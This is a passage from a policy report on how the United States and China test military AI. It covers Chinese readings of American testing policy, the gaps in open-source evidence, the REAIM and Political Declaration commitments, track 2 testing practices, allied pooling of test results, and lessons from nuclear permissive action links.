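Several Chinese experts in Bresnick's sample described American tests of AI, mainly to argue that the United States was ahead. Some also wrote that the US military had delayed expanding its uncrewed forces until its systems could work together. They treated this as a reason for China to develop common standards, not as a chance to get ahead while the Americans waited. Only a handful of experts made this argument, but it is the most direct evidence that a cautious American decision can lead Chinese experts to recommend more care.

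Chinese experts may react differently to US restraint for reasons other than technical problems. An earlier CSET study found that these experts often cited China's gap with the United States as a reason to speed up research. The study could not establish whether China would hold back if the United States did.

Both collections of articles end in 2022, before the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, issued its manual on testing AI, and made cuts to DOT&E. They therefore cannot show whether Chinese planners saw the cuts as a reason to hurry or as an American mistake. China's 2022 regulations already required combat trials, so there is no reason to treat Xi's call for rigorous testing, which came after the cuts, as a response to them.

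If Chinese experts do follow American testing policy, they can also read about the cuts to DOT&E and the Barrier Removal Board's powers, which are public. In the worked example with *r* = 0.6, a state tests only if it expects its rival to test too. A strict American manual would do little to make Beijing expect the United States to test if Chinese analysts knew how few people were left to enforce it.

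### What published sources miss about units in service

Project Maven shows how much these methods can miss. A Chinese researcher studying it in early 2018 from American speeches, contracts and press reports could have learned that it had reached troops, and might have taken that as proof of a large American lead. The same sources probably would not have shown that analysts in Somalia had stopped using it. That became public years later, when a journalist interviewed the people involved.

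Nobody has published comparable interviews with PLA operators. No public figures exist for how often a Chinese unit opens an AI tool, how many of the tool's alerts are false, or how many soldiers switch it off. Authors who know of failures may leave them out of their articles to protect their careers, and censors can remove whole articles. Many authors work in universities or companies and would not know of failures. Even those in the PLA may not have heard about its newest systems.

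Contract records can also leave out later orders for successful systems. McFaul and colleagues explain that a company that performs well on a public contract may receive further orders by invitation or without competition, and the PLA does not publish those orders. Successful systems can therefore disappear from the public record just as the PLA starts to buy them in quantity, which would make its purchases look more experimental than they are. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are also no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them or trace what happened next.

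Orders for training, repairs or updates to an existing AI system would be better evidence of adoption than a request for a new one, since a unit has little reason to maintain software it doesn't use. A contract to retest the system after an update would be better still, because it would show that the PLA was using the system and checking it.

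## Attempts to agree testing standards between states

If China and the United States agreed on how to test military AI and on what each would publish, they would have to guess less about each other's testing. Since 2023, governments have produced several joint texts on military AI, and experts from both countries have drafted testing practices in unofficial talks. There is no sign that these efforts have changed how fast either country puts AI into service. Standards shared between allies seem more likely to affect the pace of adoption, because allies can use one another's test results.

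### The 2023 Political Declaration

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US government launched in 2023, contains the most specific promise on testing. States that endorse it should give each military AI system explicit, well-defined uses and test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or updating, they should make sure its critical safety features have not deteriorated. They should also train users well enough to limit automation bias, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about these measures. The declaration is not legally binding, and it contains no maximum failure rates, inspections or penalties.

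More than 50 countries endorsed the declaration, but China did not. The United States did not need to change its own rules, because the testing clause closely follows principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes a follow-up meeting of 60 countries where the agenda again drew heavily on Pentagon practice. The United States and Bahrain took charge of a working group on assurance, which means showing that a system is fit for its intended use. A military with few AI testers might well adopt AI faster if it had a method to copy. But any such gain would be visible only in the schedules of individual programmes, which the declaration does not require anyone to publish.

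The declaration does little to bind its endorsers, because each state decides for itself how much testing is "appropriate". In December 2024 the Pentagon published its manual on testing AI, the kind of information that endorsing states had promised to release. Hegseth later cut DOT&E's staff and let a board waive testing rules, without openly breaking the declaration.

### Three summits

In 2023 the Netherlands began a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which brings together governments, companies and researchers. The first two summits produced statements of principle, a "Call to Action" in The Hague and a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul. The third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced the "Pathways to Action". China and the United States both endorsed the first document, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed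 the third, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore.

The Spanish text, REAIM (2026), has the most detail on testing. It calls on states to write testing requirements into their policies, doctrine and purchasing. They should certify systems where appropriate, in proportion to the expected benefits and risks, and link each system to the uses for which they have tested it. Users should help with development and testing, and should have time to get to know a system before operations. The signatories also acknowledge that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it. The document lists policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review and risk assessment as things states might share with one another, but it does not list test results.

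Support fell as the text became more concrete. More than 60 countries had endorsed the 2024 document, but only 35 of the 85 countries attending in A Coruña initially signed the new text. The number later grew to 45, according to the list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

The testing demands may have had little to do with the drop. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint texts (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the Trump administration also objects to international bodies setting frameworks for AI, although it still discusses the subject with allies. Ukraine signed, although it updates its drones faster than almost anyone.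 Its government evidently saw no conflict between updating quickly and promising robust testing, perhaps because the promise leaves so much to its own judgment.

In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn argue that there is a dangerous and widening gap between diplomats, who mostly discuss limits, and armed forces, which want to know how to use AI safely and well. They note that the United States and China both sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul, and suggest that middle powers continue without them. Middle powers could exchange useful advice on testing, but this advice would not reassure Washington or Beijing about the other.

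### What American and Chinese leaders have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They set no requirement for testing and gave neither side a way to check on the other. A leader who keeps control of that decision might still rely on AI software to judge whether enemy missiles are on their way, and the two presidents did not specify how reliable that software must be. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear forces, and RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

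Talks resumed in September 2026, before and during Xi's visit to Washington. US officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The lead negotiators were Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as part of consultations on the economy and trade. They were not the right officials to agree on how to test drones. The two governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with a session due in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

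Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She therefore treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. By that standard, they could be worthwhile even if they don't change how fast either country adopts military AI.

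Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced on television that both had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, in which a human must be involved before any "major military operation". The broad version could affect a drone that picks its own target after losing contact with its operator, while the narrow one would change almost nothing, since no government is known to start major operations without a person's decision.

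Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Any serious explanation would have to include testing. The Patriot and *Vincennes* shootdowns suggest that having a person present is a weak safeguard unless trials show that they can catch the system's errors in the time available.

| Text | Demand on testing | United States | China |
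|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Rigorous testing within defined uses, throughout a system's life | Led it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | General principles | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | General principles | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | None | Agreed | Agreed |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Testing in policy and purchasing, certification where appropriate | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
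| Washington summit, September 2026 | None | Agreed | Agreed |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | None announced | Agreed | Agreed, according to Bessent |

The two countries have never endorsed the same detailed testing requirement. At UN talks on autonomous weapons, China has supported a treaty against those it calls unacceptable, and the United States has opposed such a treaty. But China's 2022 definition of unacceptable weapons is so narrow that it excludes any weapon its operator can switch off. A treaty using that definition would allow the PLA to field most of the systems it has asked companies to build.

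### What experts could agree on

Unofficial talks, which diplomats call track 2 dialogues, have covered testing in much more depth than official ones. The academics and former officials who take part can speak more freely than governments because they can't commit anyone to anything. In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts finished a paper on testing military AI after nearly two years of discussion and revision. CNAS describes earlier rounds that included people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, diplomacy, computer science and business, some of them from Russia.

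They agreed on 22 practices, and *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* sets them out in full. Ten concern design and development, five concern deployment, and seven concern standards, incidents and building confidence. Several go beyond what governments have signed:

- Testers should examine a system again before every move to a different operational environment, as well as before and after its first deployment.
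- They should find out whether operators can really supervise it under operational conditions.
- In weapon control and critical decision aids that use generative AI, errors must stay within "negligible limits", which testers must specify in advance.
- Independent attackers, or "red teams", should look for errors that could be catastrophic, especially in strategic command systems.
- Programmes should plan how to update models in the field, including what each tactical unit is responsible for.

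The experts were ahead of American policy on generative AI, which the Pentagon's manual left out. The two documents are similar in many other ways. The talks can't have caused this, as many of the ideas were already standard in American testing, but the similarity suggests that the Chinese participants found American-style methods acceptable. Chinese experts had complained about missing standards at home, so they had their own reasons to want some.

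The practices contain no sample sizes and no numerical failure rates. "Negligible" could mean one error in 100, which would take roughly 300 trials to test, or one in a million, which would take roughly three million. The practices also do not provide for joint trials or for one country to inspect another's trials.

The wording also becomes more cautious where a practice would limit a government. States "should consider" what role the United Nations might have and which practices could become binding. They should also consider standards for investigating serious incidents, but the text leaves open whether anyone outside the country concerned would take part and how much of the findings to publish. The experts recommend releasing information such as design policy and the criteria for how rigorous a test must be, where national security allows. They could probably agree only to keep discussing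 these points.

Neither government has said it adopted the practices, and the last one conflicts directly with Hegseth's strategy. The experts recommend that states follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience with military AI. The principle calls for "caution, pause, and review" when the effects of something new are unknown.

Other unofficial talks have lasted longer. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and Brookings (2025) counted 11 rounds in a little over five years. Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, also co-hosted four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to its *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). Such meetings help ensure that each side has people who know the other's vocabulary, which would save time if governments ever negotiated a standard.

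### The competitive case for shared standards

A government that cares only about competing with China might still want common standards, as CNAS researchers Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin argued in *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (Breaking Defense, November 2025). They want the United States to pursue military superiority in AI while also shaping the rules.

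Trump wants allies to contribute more to defence, but the article argues that their AI will be of limited use in a joint campaign if it can't work with America's. It proposes sharing models, writing common technical standards and spreading good testing practice. It also argues that an accident in any country could turn the public against military AI and slow its adoption, so better testing in an allied country protects the American programme too. The article offers no data for either argument, and the second is harder to believe in its strong form, since the Patriot shootings did not stop the United States or its allies from using Patriot.

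Allied arrangements for testing military equipment predate modern AI. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, Stanley-Lockman (2021) counted 11 countries with bilateral test agreements with the Pentagon, most of them in Europe. Under these agreements, a country can pay to use another's test range instead of building its own, and the Pentagon can post staff to foreign facilities. A related American programme tests equipment that allies have already developed. Over 40 years, 280 of its projects led to purchases, or about seven a year. This is the best evidence that cross-border testing can speed up adoption, although it covers all kinds of equipment, not only AI, and doesn't show how long the purchases would have taken otherwise.

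Pooling results could save more time than sharing test ranges. Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have a joint test programme. If each ran 60 trials of the same recognition model and saw no failures, each could rule out a failure rate above about 5 per cent on its own. Together they would have 300 trials and could rule out a rate above about 1 per cent. At ten trials a day, each country would finish its share in six days, whereas one country would need 30 days to run all 300.

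To combine their results, the five countries would need a common standard so that they tested the same version of a model and counted failures in the same way. The combined figure would average results from five sets of conditions, so a model that failed only in the Australian desert might look more reliable to Australia than it would be there. If the model changed every 30 days, they would have to repeat the tests each time. The countries that matter most in a war over Taiwan may also not be members. Stanley-Lockman found Indo-Pacific partners under-represented in these arrangements, and neither Japan nor South Korea was on her list of test agreements.

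NATO has moved furthest towards common principles. Its 2021 AI strategy includes a reliability principle that closely matches the Pentagon's 2020 wording, under which systems should be tested within defined uses throughout their lives. This supports the CNAS claim that standards spread American practice. In 2022 NATO set up a review board and asked it to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. When the alliance revised its strategy in 2024, it still hoped to build a shared testing system across member states, using a network of affiliated test centres.

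In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, which the Americans had also bought, for its operational headquarters. The purchase came six months after NATO set out what it needed, and NATO called it one of the fastest in its history. The principles clearly didn't prevent a quick purchase, but nothing suggests that they caused it. Buying the same product solves much of the compatibility problem without a testing standard, but every headquarters that uses it may share the same faults, including any in the language models in NATO's version.

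### Why rivals find it harder

Sensitive data is the main difficulty between allies. Rivals have the problem that a useful test report also shows how to attack the system. If the PLA learned that an American drone recognised 99 per cent of vehicles in clear weather and 70 per cent in fog, it would move its vehicles in fog. A state can avoid this by publishing its methods and keeping its results secret, as the expert group in effect recommends. But methods alone show a rival only what the state intends to do. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal enough to help an attacker, which is one reason why arms control is rare.

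Verification poses further problems. Fujimoto and Benz cite three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified. Companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories, while nuclear weapons need large physical plants. AI also changes so quickly that the technology may have advanced before diplomats finish an agreement.

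Inspectors could, in principle, check whether a state fields the software it tested by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested version with that of the software on drones in service. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. If 10 per cent of the drones carried an untested version, checking 29 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. However, software is harder to inspect than missiles, because a technician could load the tested version onto a drone minutes before an inspection. A matching fingerprint also wouldn't show whether the original tests were adequate.

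The US administration has accepted understandings on AI that are neither verifiable nor enforceable, presumably because they limit so little. Its stated policy on arms control is stricter and seems to rule out a testing agreement without verification. Before those understandings, DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told senators that he would seek "verifiable and enforceable" agreements on arms control in general.

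Critics also warn that a careful state may fall behind a careless one. The danger is real if only one side pauses, and it disappears only where testing is each side's best response to testing by the other, as in some versions of the simple game. International commitments have not yet been demanding enough to show whether the critics are right.

### The lesson of nuclear locks

Rival states have shared safety ideas before without inspections. In the early 1960s the United States developed permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The immediate worry was that a rogue officer or an intruder might seize American weapons at allied bases in Europe. President Kennedy ordered locks for those weapons in June 1962.

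The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have safeguards against unauthorised nuclear launches similar to its own, because such a launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American precautions in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would learn of them. He explained the idea but kept the designs secret. The Soviet Union later built its own locks for nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much the speech contributed, since Soviet leaders already had good reason to want control over their own officers.

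In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Neither side had to inspect the other's safeguards, because each had its own interest in keeping its weapons secure.

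Some of this applies to AI. Both armed forces want weapons that work, so each might adopt a good testing idea from the other without any promise or inspection. The 2026 incident channel resembles the 1971 notification clause, but the 1971 agreement specified which kinds of incident required a message, while public accounts of the new channel do not. The expert group's proposal to define incidents by type and severity would help fill that gap.

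The comparison with nuclear locks fails on the most important point, because sharing test methods can make the other side's weapons more effective. A lock makes a bomb harder to misuse without making it more destructive, whereas a better test of target recognition shows engineers which errors to fix, and the corrected weapon will hit more of what its owner aims at. An American official who taught the PLA to test its missiles well would be helping it to sink American ships. Washington limited what it would share even about locks, and in the 1990s it reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with them.

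The incentives also differ, because a Soviet nuclear accident threatened American cities, whereas a Chinese drone that can't find its target mainly harms China and would help the United States in a war. McNaughton could explain the main idea of a lock in a speech, and a good design lasted for years, but testing AI well requires data, simulators and trained people, and has to continue as the models change.

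Shared tests make most sense where a failure would endanger both sides and the test reveals little about combat performance. For example, if both countries' uncrewed boats patrol the same waters, each would benefit if the other's boats reliably stopped or turned away when they lost contact with their operators. The two could agree on how to test this in harbour, with jammed radios and a few obstacles, without disclosing how well their boats find a target.
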